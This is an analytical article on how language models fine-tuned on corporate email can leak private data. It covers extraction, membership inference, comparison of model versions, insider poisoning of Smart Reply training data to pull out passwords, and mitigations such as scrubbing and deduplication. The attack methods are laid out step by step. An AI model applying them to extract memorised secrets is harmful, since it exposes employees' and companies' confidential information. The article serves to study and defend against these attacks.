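An attacker who generates more answers also has more wrong ones to reject, and token probabilities help with this. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model pretrained on the Pile. They gave it 50 tokens from each of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 continuations for each and picked the one with the highest probability. This continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly in about 51 per cent of cases, although the benchmark uses passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract. More elaborate scoring methods improved the result by less than one percentage point. On the Enron phone numbers, a correct number had a higher probability than a wrong one in about 91 per cent of comparisons. An interface that reports probabilities therefore helps an attacker to separate real numbers from invented ones.

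The attack can use only the words before the secret, and emails often have few of them. Enron messages typically name the recipient at the top, before any other identifier, so an attacker who wants that name has almost no preceding text to use. When Lukas and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the text of Enron emails up to a blanked-out name, it supplied the right name in 1.8 per cent of cases.

### Filling a gap and testing a suspicion

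A company may release or sell messages with the names removed, and an attacker can try to recover a name from the text on both sides of the gap. Suppose the redacted email reads "We will bid 42 million for [blank] and close the Leeds site in March." Lukas and colleagues would first use a public model to fill any other gaps with plausible words. They would then have the tuned model continue the sentence from the gap 64 times and collect the names it produced. Finally, they would put each name into the full sentence and choose the one that made the whole sentence most probable. The words after the gap matter at this last step, since a model that has stored the email will give the removed name, "Harrow Tools", a higher probability when "Leeds" and "March" follow.

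On Enron emails, this raised GPT-2 Large's success rate from 1.8 to 12.7 per cent. Most failures happened because the model had not produced the right name. When it had, the method chose that name about 70 per cent of the time. The inference attack gives the attacker a list of candidates, so the model does not have to produce the name itself.

| Attack on GPT-2 Large tuned on Enron emails | Ordinary fine-tuning | With differential privacy |
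|---|---|---|
| Free sampling, share of identifiers found | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Blanked name, text before the gap only | 1.8% | 0.04% |
| Blanked name, text on both sides | 12.7% | 0.6% |
| Blanked name, 100 candidates | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| Blanked name, 500 candidates | 34.1% | 1.9% |

Picking at random from 100 names would succeed 1 per cent of the time. All the candidates appeared somewhere in the training emails, so the attack had to connect a name with a particular message, not just recognise a name the model had seen. An attacker who can already narrow down the candidates is therefore a greater worry for a company than one who knows nothing. A rival bidder, for example, may already know that only a dozen toolmakers are for sale, a much shorter list than those in the experiment. The experiment did not test takeover targets, though, and a deal discussed throughout a thread could be easier or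 harder to recover than a name mentioned in passing.

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a given complete text. A rival who has seen an unsigned draft about the Harrow bid could use this test to learn whether the draft came from the manufacturer's files. The usual sign is that the model assigns the text an unexpectedly high probability. Since ordinary sentences also have high probabilities, a good test compares the tuned model with others trained on similar data. With this method, Lukas and colleagues scored a training sentence from the court cases higher than an unused sentence 96 per cent of the time.

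Other teams have found membership inference much weaker. Luo, Chen and colleagues tried eight membership tests on pretrained models, using text containing email addresses. The tests scored only 50 to 60 per cent on the same scale, where 50 is chance. A single text influences a model far less in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Results for fine-tuned models also vary. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, one test scored between 51 and 74 per cent when all four models used the same training settings. When the team chose the settings for performance on the models' tasks, the same test scored above 96 per cent on three of the four.

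A successful membership test does not mean that the attacker can extract the text. Noor and colleagues used the same test to predict which planted strings their models would reproduce, and it scored 54 per cent, barely above chance. Membership inference also requires the attacker to have the suspected text already, so it can confirm that a leaked draft was in the training data but cannot reveal a draft the attacker has never seen.

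### Comparing two versions of a model

Companies update their models as new messages arrive. Someone who can query both the old and the new version can look for text that became more probable in between. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied this kind of attack in 2020. A simple score for a text $s$ is

$$\text{gain}(s) = \log p_{\text{new}}(s) - \log p_{\text{old}}(s).$$

Suppose the update included Pettifer's email and raised the probability of "Harrow" after "We will bid 42 million for" from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, a gain of about 10.8 for that token. A stock phrase such as "Please find attached" might rise from 30 to 36 per cent, a gain of less than 0.2. Ranking by gain therefore puts "Harrow" near the top, where ranking by probability alone would put the stock phrase. The attacker can score suspected sentences one by one, or build new ones by repeatedly choosing tokens whose probability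 rose sharply.

An earlier version of the model may be easy to get. Many companies tune models whose original weights anyone can download, and an employee with access to a LoRA adapter can detach it to obtain the original. An outsider who knows which base model the company used can therefore compare the tuned model with its base without waiting for an update, provided the company's interface reports probabilities. Furukawa and Oprea describe 2025 work by Li and colleagues that used this comparison to improve the extraction of fine-tuning data.

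If an interface returns only text, the attacker can sample both the old and new versions of the model and remove from the new model's outputs anything the old one also produced, as Sun and colleagues did to check their email-sorting results. This removes many of the names the old model already knew, but misses any that don't appear in its sample.

Comparing two versions of a model works best when the update between them is small. If a company adds one week's messages, a large gain in a sentence's probability suggests that somebody wrote it that week. If it adds a year's worth, the price of the Harrow bid is harder to pick out among new product names, a change of address and thousands of other harmless new details. A message that the old version had already learned well will show little gain. Removing a message can also draw attention to it. If the company deletes Pettifer's email and retrains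 the model, the sentences that lose the most probability may indicate what it removed.

None of the email experiments described here measured how much an attacker learns from successive updates to the same corporate model. The way training works makes the attack possible, but its success rate in an office is uncertain.

### Memory or guesswork

A model can give a correct answer without having stored it. If an attacker asks for Owen Hale's email address and the model replies with owen.hale@company.com, it may have guessed the address from the company's usual format. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the leakage in earlier studies was guessing of this kind.

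They measured how much of the answer the prompt had already given away. For a prompt $p$ and a secret $s$, the overlap is

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest run of characters that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}.$$

The score for each email address was the average, weighted by length, of separate scores for the parts before and after the @ sign. A prompt that contains Owen's full name reveals everything before the @ sign, whereas one that says only "the Leeds manager" reveals almost nothing.

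The team tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion weights, completed about 1 per cent of the email addresses when given the preceding text. The overlap averaged 0.90 for these successes and 0.50 for the failures, and almost no success had an overlap below 0.5. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers supplied only a person's name, about 80 per cent of the addresses the models got right were at Gmail, and most of those closely followed the name.

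The most persuasive evidence came from addresses and phone numbers that were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the models completed these about as often as the ones they had trained on. If the successes had come from memory, the models should have completed the training items more often.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test on Enron emails with GPT-J-6B, which had trained on them as part of the Pile. The model completed 333 addresses, slightly under 1 per cent, with an average overlap of 0.77 compared with 0.55 for the failures. That supports the objection, but less strongly than the web results, because some of the completed addresses could still have little overlap. When an address follows the person's name, a high overlap also shows only that the model could have guessed it. The team studied only what models learn in pretraining, so its results do not show that models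 fine-tuned on a small archive merely guess.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used stricter controls on the Enron emails. They discarded every address that matched one of six standard patterns, such as first.last or an initial followed by the surname. They chose 200 of the remaining addresses, then gave three models each owner's name and asked for the address. They also invented 100 employees with addresses that did not occur in the corpus, so a model could produce one of these addresses only by guessing.

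Even so, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, produced 15.5 per cent of the real addresses. Qwen3.5-397B produced 5 per cent and Qwen3-8B 0.5 per cent, or one address. The researchers reported no correct answers for the decoys. When they asked DeepSeek to list Enron addresses but gave it no names, 82 per cent of those it gave were real. Further training with reinforcement learning on facts unrelated to Enron raised all three models' scores.

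These results are hard to explain as guesswork, although the decoys are a weaker check than they appear. The decoy addresses combined part of a name with two arbitrary digits, so guessing would almost never have produced one. Some of the real addresses may have followed a less common but predictable pattern that the six filters missed. Decoys built on the same patterns as the remaining real addresses would have tested this better. The models had learned the addresses in pretraining, so the rates do not apply to a company's private archive.

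For fine-tuning, the best answer to the objection that the model is only guessing is to vary how many times it trains on the same secret. Noor and colleagues did this with 50 addresses and phone numbers in Gemma-2-2B. The model produced none of them after training on one copy, 36 per cent after five, 90 per cent after ten and 98 per cent after 50. Guessing cannot explain that rise, because extra copies do not improve a guess. Random canaries, such as the ones Carlini and colleagues planted, also meet the objection, because nothing in the surrounding text hints at the digits.

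In the phone-number study by Al Sahili and colleagues, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points for Llama and 50 for Qwen when the training data contained five copies of an email instead of one. This increase is difficult to explain without memorisation if the groups of emails were otherwise alike. The single-copy rates of 33.5 and 44.8 per cent are less certain evidence because they may include some guesses. Office numbers often share their first digits with others in the same email, and the researchers did not report how many numbers the models could complete without fine-tuning.

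Lukas and colleagues removed every answer that the untuned model also got right. This filters out answers guessed from famous names or obvious hints in the text, but not those inferred from patterns learned during fine-tuning. After training on thousands of Enron emails, a model may apply the company's address format to a name in the prompt. One of the team's results fits this explanation. From the models trained with differential privacy, the researchers recovered no real Enron phone numbers, but they did recover email addresses of similar length, which they noted typically resembled their owners' names.

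### What the results mean for a company

Most of the fine-tuned models in these experiments are small by current standards. On email, Lukas and colleagues used GPT-2, with at most 1.6 billion weights, and Al Sahili and colleagues used open models of 1 and 1.5 billion. Sun and colleagues used Curie, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered for fine-tuning. When Al Sahili and colleagues compared pretrained models, the share of passages the models completed exactly rose from 20 per cent with 125 million weights to 71 per cent with six billion. On the Enron emails, the reconstruction attack recovered 6 per cent of names from the smallest GPT-2 and 15 per cent from the largest.

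The leakage that fine-tuning adds may not grow in proportion to model size. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of identifiers researchers could extract from models of 8 to 12 billion weights, although larger models reproduced more in total. A company that tunes a much larger model has little direct evidence about its own risk, and should not treat a low rate from a small model as an upper limit.

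The experiments also measure mainly what is easy to check. A program can check whether a phone number appears in the training data, but someone has to read an answer to decide whether it gives away a negotiating position. Sun and colleagues counted dollar amounts, but "42 million" means little unless the model connects it with Harrow. The closest evidence on longer content comes from Furukawa and Oprea, who recovered whole questions, but those were mathematics and coding problems. None of these studies tested whether a tuned model discloses a business plan, the terms of a negotiation or a lawyer's advice, so their percentages don't measure the chance that such a secret will come out.

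A plan may be easier or harder to extract from a model than a phone number. A plan usually appears in many messages, which gives the model more chances to learn it than a phone number in a single email. But colleagues describe the plan in different words each time, so the model may store only a general idea, and an attacker would find it hard to tell a real plan from a plausible one the model made up.

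A company can test its own model more thoroughly than an outsider can, because it knows what the messages said. It can choose real secrets of several kinds, give the model the text that came before each one, and have people who know the facts judge the answers. Putting the same questions to the model from before it was trained on the messages shows how many correct answers come from guessing or public knowledge. The company needs to test a model trained with the settings it actually uses, and repeat the test after each update. It can also stop the model from reporting token probabilities, which makes it harder for attackers to rank and compare outputs but doesn't stop attacks that need only the model's text.

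The results for partly informed attackers matter most when the users are employees. They know their colleagues' names, the subject lines of old threads and the company's standard wording, so they already have much of the information the stronger attacks require.

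## Leakage between colleagues when the model stays inside the company

A company that runs a tuned model on its own servers can keep outsiders away from it, but many of the company's secrets are also kept from its own staff. The mail system protects these with separate permissions. Pettifer can open her own mailbox, the personnel team can open the pay folder, and Owen Hale, who manages the Leeds site, can open neither. Training combines all these messages in one set of weights, and everyone with access to the model queries the same weights. *Position*, a Microsoft paper on access control for workplace AI (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), describes this as flattening the company's internal data silos.

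### A pay review and a salary letter

Suppose the head of personnel emails Pettifer about the annual pay review:

> Grade 6 engineers get 4.5 per cent from April. Leeds gets nothing this year. Please keep this between us until the letters go out.

Only the sender and recipient can open an email between two employees. When the company collects mail for fine-tuning, an export program copies the email's text into a training file but not its access control list. Copying the list as well would not help much, because the model would only learn to predict the names on it, like any other words.

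After training, the model gives "4.5 per cent" a high probability in text about grade 6 pay. Owen asks it to draft a letter telling one of his engineers about this year's rise. The system checks that Owen may use the model, but it doesn't check document permissions, because he isn't opening a document. The model computes its answer from his request and its weights, so the head of personnel would get the same probabilities for the same request. If the model has stored the email well enough, the draft contains the 4.5 per cent figure and perhaps a line about Leeds being left out.

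Owen may take the number for a placeholder, or he may send the letter. He never opened the pay review, so the mail system has no record that he has seen it. The model could equally have made up a figure, and Owen can't easily tell a real figure from an invented one.

The company could add Owen's name and department to each request and tell the model to answer accordingly. The model would have to work out which of the facts in its weights came from messages that Owen may not read. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) says that current models have no built-in mechanism for this kind of fine-grained control, and proposes one.

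Bhatt and colleagues give a similar example of an employee outside HR learning about compensation policies from a tuned model. They argue that the employee could learn this deliberately or by accident, and that the model could paraphrase the policies when disclosing them. For tuned models, they cite other teams' extraction results and do not themselves measure leakage between colleagues. A colleague could also infer a secret from many individually harmless messages. Researchers have measured deliberate probing far more thoroughly than the other routes.

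### Employees who probe the model

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) summarises the agency's definition of insider threats, which covers accidental compromise as well as espionage and sabotage. An employee trying to extract secrets from a tuned model may also have written some of its training data, and can exploit that.

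*Active Data Pattern Extraction Attacks on Generative Language Models* (Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) tests an attack on Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to an incoming email or chat message. The attacker could be an employee whose own mail the company uses for training. The attacker sends the message "Give me all passwords" and answers it from a second account with a list of fake passwords, each after the word "password". A model trained on this exchange learns to respond to the request with a list of passwords. When the attacker later sends the same request, some of the passwords in the suggested replies belong to other people.

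The team trained two small models, GPT-2 and Bert2Bert, on 100,000 pairs of Reddit messages and replies. They planted 100 secrets of each type in the replies and included each attack message five times. The attacker then sent up to 20 versions of the request and read three suggested replies to each. When a secret appeared only once in the training data, the attacker recovered nothing from the replies. With ten copies of each secret, the average results for GPT-2 were as follows.

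| Type of secret | Recovered out of 100 after ten passes | Recovered out of 100 after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Email names | 21.8 | 3.0 |
| Passwords | 37.0 | 22.4 |
| Email name and password together | 17.0 | 0.8 |

Two passes over the training data gave the lowest loss on held-back messages, so an engineer who stopped training at the usual point would still have exposed more than a fifth of the passwords. The passwords came from a public list of common ones, but guessing is unlikely to explain the result, because it would have worked just as well when each password appeared only once. Smart Reply products aim for varied suggestions, and with 20 requests, a method that produced them revealed about twice as many passwords as one that produced three similar suggestions.

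This attack depended on a fixed label before each secret, such as "password", that the attacker could imitate, and a takeover plan has no such label. Furukawa and Oprea removed this requirement by planting ordinary-looking examples that each asked for a question on some topic and then gave one. With 50 of these among about 5,000 training examples, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 8.8 per cent of other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4 per cent. The best filtering method the researchers tried caught 39 per cent of the planted examples.

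They also tested an attacker who could only chat with a model whose provider kept the conversations for later training. With 100 planted examples, this attacker recovered 3.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 8.4 per cent for one who could write both sides of each example. An employee is in the same position as the chat-only attacker if the company adds staff conversations with its assistant to the next round of tuning. The data consisted of mathematics and coding problems, so the rates for email may differ.

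### Disclosure in ordinary drafting

Most employees will never attack the model, but they may accept its suggestions hundreds of times a week. *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021) looked for text from one user that an autocomplete tool would offer to others. At each position in the training data, the researchers gave the trained model the preceding words and checked whether its top suggestion was the word the user had written next. Anyone who typed the same beginning could get a run of correct suggestions by pressing the Tab key, so the researchers called this the "tab attack". They then kept only the runs that appeared in a single user's writing.

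A small model trained on a month of Reddit posts from 4.4 million users produced 3,757 of these runs of tokens. Of the 759 that were longer than nine tokens, 728 came from sentences that bots had posted between 50 and 34,372 times. Company archives contain similar text, such as the notices that a payroll system sends every month, so a secret known to only one sender can still appear many times in the archive.

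Even a model trained only on news articles correctly suggested 159 runs that were unique to a single Reddit user. The team therefore compared the perplexity of each run under the tuned model with its perplexity under a model that had not trained on that user's text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A value of 100 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely tokens. The team's score, which they named leakage epsilon, is the largest gap over all unique runs $w$:

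$$\epsilon_l = \max_w \log \frac{\text{perplexity of } w \text{ under the comparison model}}{\text{perplexity of } w \text{ under the tuned model}}.$$

Despite its name, this score describes one trained model and, unlike the epsilon of differential privacy, does not guarantee anything. The Reddit model scored 17.75. When the team counted only sequences that occurred once, the score fell to 4.60, which means the worst sequence's perplexity was still about 100 times as high under the comparison model as under the Reddit model. A larger GPT-2-type model, tuned on 1.5 million posts without repeated sentences, scored 11.96. Many of its high-scoring sequences contained personal identifiers.

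The test shows what a model could reveal to someone who types the exact beginning of a passage, but a colleague usually writes in different words. The wording makes a large difference in pretrained models. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the words before an email address or Twitter handle cut English leakage to between a quarter and a third. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), ordinary sentences drew out far less near-verbatim text than exact beginnings did. But with no prompt, or only a minimal cue, some models reproduced at least as much as they did with exact beginnings.

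A new release of a model can be less likely than the previous one to disclose training data by accident, but more likely to disclose it to an attacker. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) found this when comparing two releases of the model OLMo-7B. Given nearly 8,000 ordinary programming and mathematics problems, the models occasionally disclosed email addresses and phone numbers from their training data, but no secret keys.

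ICLE, a US law and economics think tank, says that when models reproduce training text, they typically do so in response to targeted or adversarial prompts. The pretraining results partly support this, but they are a weaker guide to models tuned on a small archive. Sun and colleagues tuned an autocomplete model on Enron emails, and it revealed identifiers without any adversarial wording in the prompts. When Borkar and colleagues gave a model a prompt about girls' fencing, it produced a passage about women's sport that contained an Enron address.

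Even rare leaks can matter in a large office. If 300 employees each ask for 20 drafts a day, they receive about 1.5 million drafts over 250 working days. If one draft in 100,000 revealed a restricted detail to someone who shouldn't see it, there would be 15 leaks a year. That rate is invented, because no published experiment gives the real rate for a model tuned on workplace messages.

Fine-tuning may also weaken a model's ability to leave private details out of a message. In an example from *Privacy Collapse* (2026), researchers asked for a message to a team lead requesting a move to another project. The system also supplied stored notes about the user's divorce, therapy and finances. The fine-tuned model included private details from the notes, while the original model left them out. These details came from the notes supplied with the request rather than from memorised training data. A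 model with the same weakness might be more likely to include a pay figure from its training data.

### The same fact in other words

Suppose the draft tells Owen that engineers at this level can expect "a little under 5 per cent". That would reveal information from the pay review without copying its wording. According to *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), Zeng and colleagues call this idea memorisation and distinguish it from verbatim copying and paraphrase.

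When Furukawa and Oprea also counted matches in meaning, the share of training questions that Llama-3.1-8B reproduced after ordinary fine-tuning doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 per cent. But this looser count accepted questions with different numbers, so a draft that promised Owen's engineer 3 per cent could match the pay email without revealing the real figure.

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested whether a plain question could extract a fact that was not a personal identifier. They added 100 invented patients to 5,000 artificial medical records and gave each patient a made-up medicine, such as Mabsartinib. They then tuned two models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, and measured the probability each assigned to the medicine's name when given either the patient's record up to that name or a question such as which medication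 starting with M the patient had been prescribed.

Leakage generally increased with the number of copies, and for Qwen the results of the two tests had a correlation of 0.84. Removing names and addresses before training gave little protection, because the leaked fact was a medicine, not a name or address. Such a fact is closer to a business secret than a phone number is, since the model has to connect it with the right person. Still, the question supplied the first letter of the answer. The test also measured the probability of an exact word, so it doesn't show how often a user would see the fact in a paraphrase.

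Testing whether a model can complete a training text word for word is an imperfect guide to what it will disclose in chat. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* reports experiments on models tuned on invented biographies. Better verbatim memorisation did not necessarily increase leakage through chat, and a smaller model could leak more if it was better at processing knowledge. Some attributes were easier to extract than others. A company that checks only whether its model can finish the pay email may therefore not notice that the model will answer a direct question about grade 6 pay.

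Information can also affect the tone or content of an answer that never mentions it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for stories. The word never appeared, but a judge comparing two stories could pick the one written with a given secret up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The paper's business example is a financial assistant told not to mention that its company is low on capital. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in routine answers from models that had correctly refused to reveal a secret. In both experiments the secret was in the prompt, so it is uncertain whether facts learned from old emails would affect answers in the same way.

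### Inference from harmless messages

Secrets can also emerge from messages that are harmless on their own. Employees might book rooms near Harrow Tools in one email, ask a lawyer about competition rules for toolmakers in another, and postpone a computer purchase until after the 9th in a third. Together, these emails suggest a takeover. Similarly, an expiring lease, a hiring freeze and a budget that ends in March might point to a redundancy plan.

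Intelligence and security researchers call this the mosaic effect. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) traces the evidence to 1951, when analysts used only public sources to reproduce most of a classified order of battle, a record of military units and their organisation. A tuned model could contribute by inferring the secret during training or by supplying the pieces for an employee to combine.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that the first is possible. The researchers gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these and known cities. No training example included the real name of a coded city. The tuned models still beat a baseline at naming the cities and their countries and at answering questions about their food. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt, the models essentially failed, so the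 tuned models had probably worked out the locations during training.

The experiment used about 5,000 examples for each city, all with the same kind of clue. A takeover might leave only a few dozen messages, each with a different kind of clue and mixed with thousands about other matters. The researchers also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so newer models may do better still. But the experiment does not show that a model tuned on office email would work out a takeover.

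Models also have trouble combining facts that they learned separately. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, the models answered at least 94 per cent of questions that required linking up to three facts. From memory, they answered only 37 to 64 per cent of questions that required linking two, even though they knew each fact. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, which researchers call the two-hop curse. A model can state a new fact but not use it in a further inference. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) presents an editing method that largely overcomes this, so the weakness may not last.

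An employee can already get around the weakness by asking the tuned model about the rooms, the lawyer and the delayed purchase separately, then putting the answers into one prompt. The nearest test with business documents is *MosaicLeaks* (2026), in which an adversary tries to infer private company information from an AI agent's web searches. The agent reads the documents while it works, so the test does not measure leakage from training. Restricting the model to users who are allowed to read all the training messages would not fully prevent inference, because Owen might be allowed to read every clue.

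### Contracts, logs and easier routes

Leakage to colleagues arguably matters less than leakage to strangers. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and can lose their jobs for breaking them, and the company can log every question and answer. A dishonest employee may also have easier ways to learn about the pay review, such as asking a friend in personnel or searching for a spreadsheet saved in the wrong folder. The spreadsheet would also be more reliable, since a model may give a false figure.

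This objection is convincing when the secret is minor, when the users already have access to most of the messages, or when the company can undo the harm. A ten-person finance team that tunes a model on its own shared mailbox faces little risk from its members. Logging also works well against crude attacks. Few security teams would overlook a request for all passwords, although Jayaraman and colleagues obtained about ten of the 100 planted passwords with a single request.

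Logs are much less useful when the request looks innocent, such as Owen's request for a salary letter. A reviewer would recognise the leak only by knowing what the pay email said. Data loss prevention tools look for patterns such as card numbers, but as Bhatt and colleagues point out, they cannot detect whether an answer came from training data that the reader isn't allowed to see. A log that stores full answers also creates another copy of the secret. Contracts do little to prevent accidents, because the employee has not chosen to break a rule. The argument about easier routes applies only if the employee is looking for the secret, but a draft can reveal a plan that Owen didn't know existed.

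Showing some information to the wrong colleague is harmful even if it goes no further. In many legal systems, a lawyer's advice is privileged only while the client keeps it confidential. Opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand to see privileged advice. US courts often ask whether a company limited the advice to employees who needed it. If several hundred people can query a model trained on that advice, an opponent could argue that the company did not limit access in this way. The outcome would depend on the court and the facts, but a confidentiality clause in every employment contract might not be enough to preserve the privilege.

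Inside information, which could move a share price if made public, raises a similar problem. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to keep a list of everyone who has access to it, and lets them delay announcing it only while they can keep it confidential. If Harrow Tools were a listed company and the model might reveal the bid to any user, the company would struggle to draw up that list. An employee who learned of the bid from a draft could buy shares before anyone read the log.

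A hijacked account removes most of the protection that the objection relies on. An intruder who steals Owen's password has signed no contract with the company and does not fear dismissal, and the logs show Owen's name. The intruder can read only Owen's permitted messages in the mail system, but also has a chance to extract text from Pettifer's mailbox and the pay folder through the tuned model.

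## Removing sensitive details before training

Scrubbing is the removal or replacement of sensitive details in text. If a company deletes the password plum-tractor-88 from every message before training, no prompt will extract it from the model, so scrubbing works against both outsiders and colleagues. But it removes only what a person or a program has recognised as sensitive.

### From mailboxes to a training file

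The company first chooses which mailboxes to use. A model that will answer customers' complaints can learn from the customer service team's mail and does not need Pettifer's. Leaving out the mailboxes of lawyers, the personnel team and senior managers removes the prices, plans and diagnoses in them without anyone having to spot each one, but it does not remove copies in other mailboxes. If the head of personnel forwarded the Harrow thread to someone in customer service, the bid is still in the archive.

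Next, software deletes duplicate messages and the old text quoted under replies, which leaves less to check. It then looks for identifiers, most simply by matching a pattern such as "07 followed by nine digits" for a British mobile number. Some patterns also include arithmetic. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so checking it rules out nine in ten random strings of the same length. Patterns work well on phone numbers, card numbers and email addresses. They work less well on surnames, which have no fixed form, and on passwords, because a string like plum-tractor-88 could also be a product code.

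Finding names requires a tagger, a model trained on text in which people have marked the names by hand. It uses the surrounding words to label each word as part of the name of a person, organisation or place, or as none of these. In Pettifer's email, "Harrow" is a company, but the word can also mean a London borough or a farm tool. In "We will bid 42 million for Harrow Tools", the neighbouring words show that it is a company. The subject line contains only "Harrow", so a tagger that processes it separately has no surrounding words to use.

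A general language model can follow broader instructions, such as "mark anything that identifies a person or gives access to a system". It would probably catch the password, because the sentence makes clear that it is one. This need not be expensive. Reading 600 million messages that average 100 tokens each, or 60 billion tokens in total, would cost $6,000 at 10 cents per million tokens. The company may prefer to run the model on its own machines, since sending unscrubbed messages to an outside supplier would itself be a disclosure.

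The software then replaces what it has found. With blanks, Pettifer's email becomes:

> We will bid 42 million for [ORGANISATION] and close the [PLACE] site in March. Say nothing to [PERSON]'s team before the 9th. The deal folder password is [PASSWORD].

Finally, human reviewers compare a sample of the cleaned messages with the originals. If the software misses a fraction $p$ of identifiers, the chance that it removed all $n$ identifiers in the sample is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives $n \approx 3/p$, so reviewers need to check about 3,000 identifiers without finding a miss to be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent. Rare secrets usually won't appear in a sample of this size. If one message in 100,000 gives the terms of a takeover, a random sample of 3,000 messages has only a 3 per cent chance of including one.

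### How much the software misses

A detector's recall is the share of real identifiers it finds. Many published figures come from text that is tidier than office email. In *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues reported a recall of about 97 per cent on one collection of hospital notes and 99 per cent on another. The large English tagger in Flair, an open-source library, scores about 91 per cent on a measure that penalises false alarms as well as misses. It was tested on a collection that includes news, broadcasts, phone conversations and web pages.

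A company can't assume that either rate will hold for its own chat archive. Colleagues write names in lower case, shorten them, misspell them and refer to people by descriptions such as "the new guy in payroll". To measure recall on such text, somebody first has to mark every identifier by hand, and companies rarely release their messages. Newer language models may well do better than these older taggers, but a company would have to test them on its own messages to know by how much.

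Even software with excellent recall misses many identifiers in a large archive. If 600 million messages contain one identifier each, software that finds 99.9 per cent of them misses 600,000. At 99 per cent it misses six million, and at 97 per cent it misses 18 million. Real messages often contain several identifiers, although many of these are in headers and signatures, where they are easy to find.

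The names a tagger misses are unlikely to be spread evenly across people. A tagger that overlooks an unusual surname in one message will probably overlook it in others, so a few people may account for thousands of misses while most have none. The model is also likely to memorise a name that survives in thousands of messages.

If the threshold for marking a word as sensitive is lowered, the software misses fewer sensitive details but wrongly marks more harmless words. It might then blank out "March" and "Bill" wherever they occur, along with product names the model was supposed to learn. Removing every noun from a message would make it safe to train on, but the model would learn nothing useful from it.

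### What deduplication adds

Deduplication limits how often the model trains on whatever the detectors missed. To find exact copies, software computes a short fingerprint of each message and keeps one message per fingerprint. For near-copies, it splits each message into short runs of words and compares the two sets of runs, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of runs in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{number of runs in } A \text{ or } B}.$$

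If the similarity score for two messages exceeds a chosen limit, say 0.8, the software deletes one of them. Quoted text needs a separate rule, such as cutting everything after "On Tuesday, Joan Pettifer wrote:".

In the earlier example, the archive held 21 copies of the sentence about the Harrow bid. Removing duplicates across mailboxes leaves seven. Then removing quoted text leaves one, so over three training passes the model trains on the sentence three times instead of 63.

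Research on pretraining suggests that a reduction of this size matters. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a sequence with one. Deduplication offers less protection when a model is fine-tuned on a small archive. In the phone-number experiment by Al Sahili and colleagues, the models completed at least a third of the numbers from emails that appeared only once, so deduplication alone would have left many of them exposed.

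Deduplication also misses reworded copies. If the lawyer writes "At 42 we are well above their last valuation", her sentence shares almost no runs of words with Pettifer's, so both stay in the data. Copies with smaller changes can also fall below the limit. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that a copy with some words altered could contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

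Near-duplicate removal can also protect people unequally. If 400 pay notices differ only in the name and the amount, the software may keep one and delete the other 399 as duplicates. The training data would then still contain the name and pay of the employee in the remaining notice.

### Blanks and consistent stand-ins

Replacing every name with the same tag makes it hard to follow who did what. After scrubbing, a thread may read "[PERSON] asked [PERSON] to approve the order, but [PERSON] refused", which doesn't show whether two people were involved or three. Many pipelines therefore give each name its own consistent label. For example, Owen becomes Person_203 in every message, Leeds becomes Site_4 and Harrow Tools becomes Company_17. If the support desk's tickets, the code archive and the payroll use the same labels, a developer can trace one task through all of them. Database engineers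 call this referential integrity, meaning that every reference to a record still leads to the right record.

The same links help anyone who wants to know who Person_203 is. Suppose that Owen appears in 2,000 messages and that each has one chance in 1,000 of containing enough to give him away, such as a mention of his speech at a trade fair. With blanks, an attacker would recognise Owen in two messages on average and learn only what those two say about him. With a consistent stand-in, the chance that at least one message identifies him is

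$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86,$$

and that single message also reveals whom the other 1,999 are about. (The calculation treats the messages as independent, which real ones are not.)

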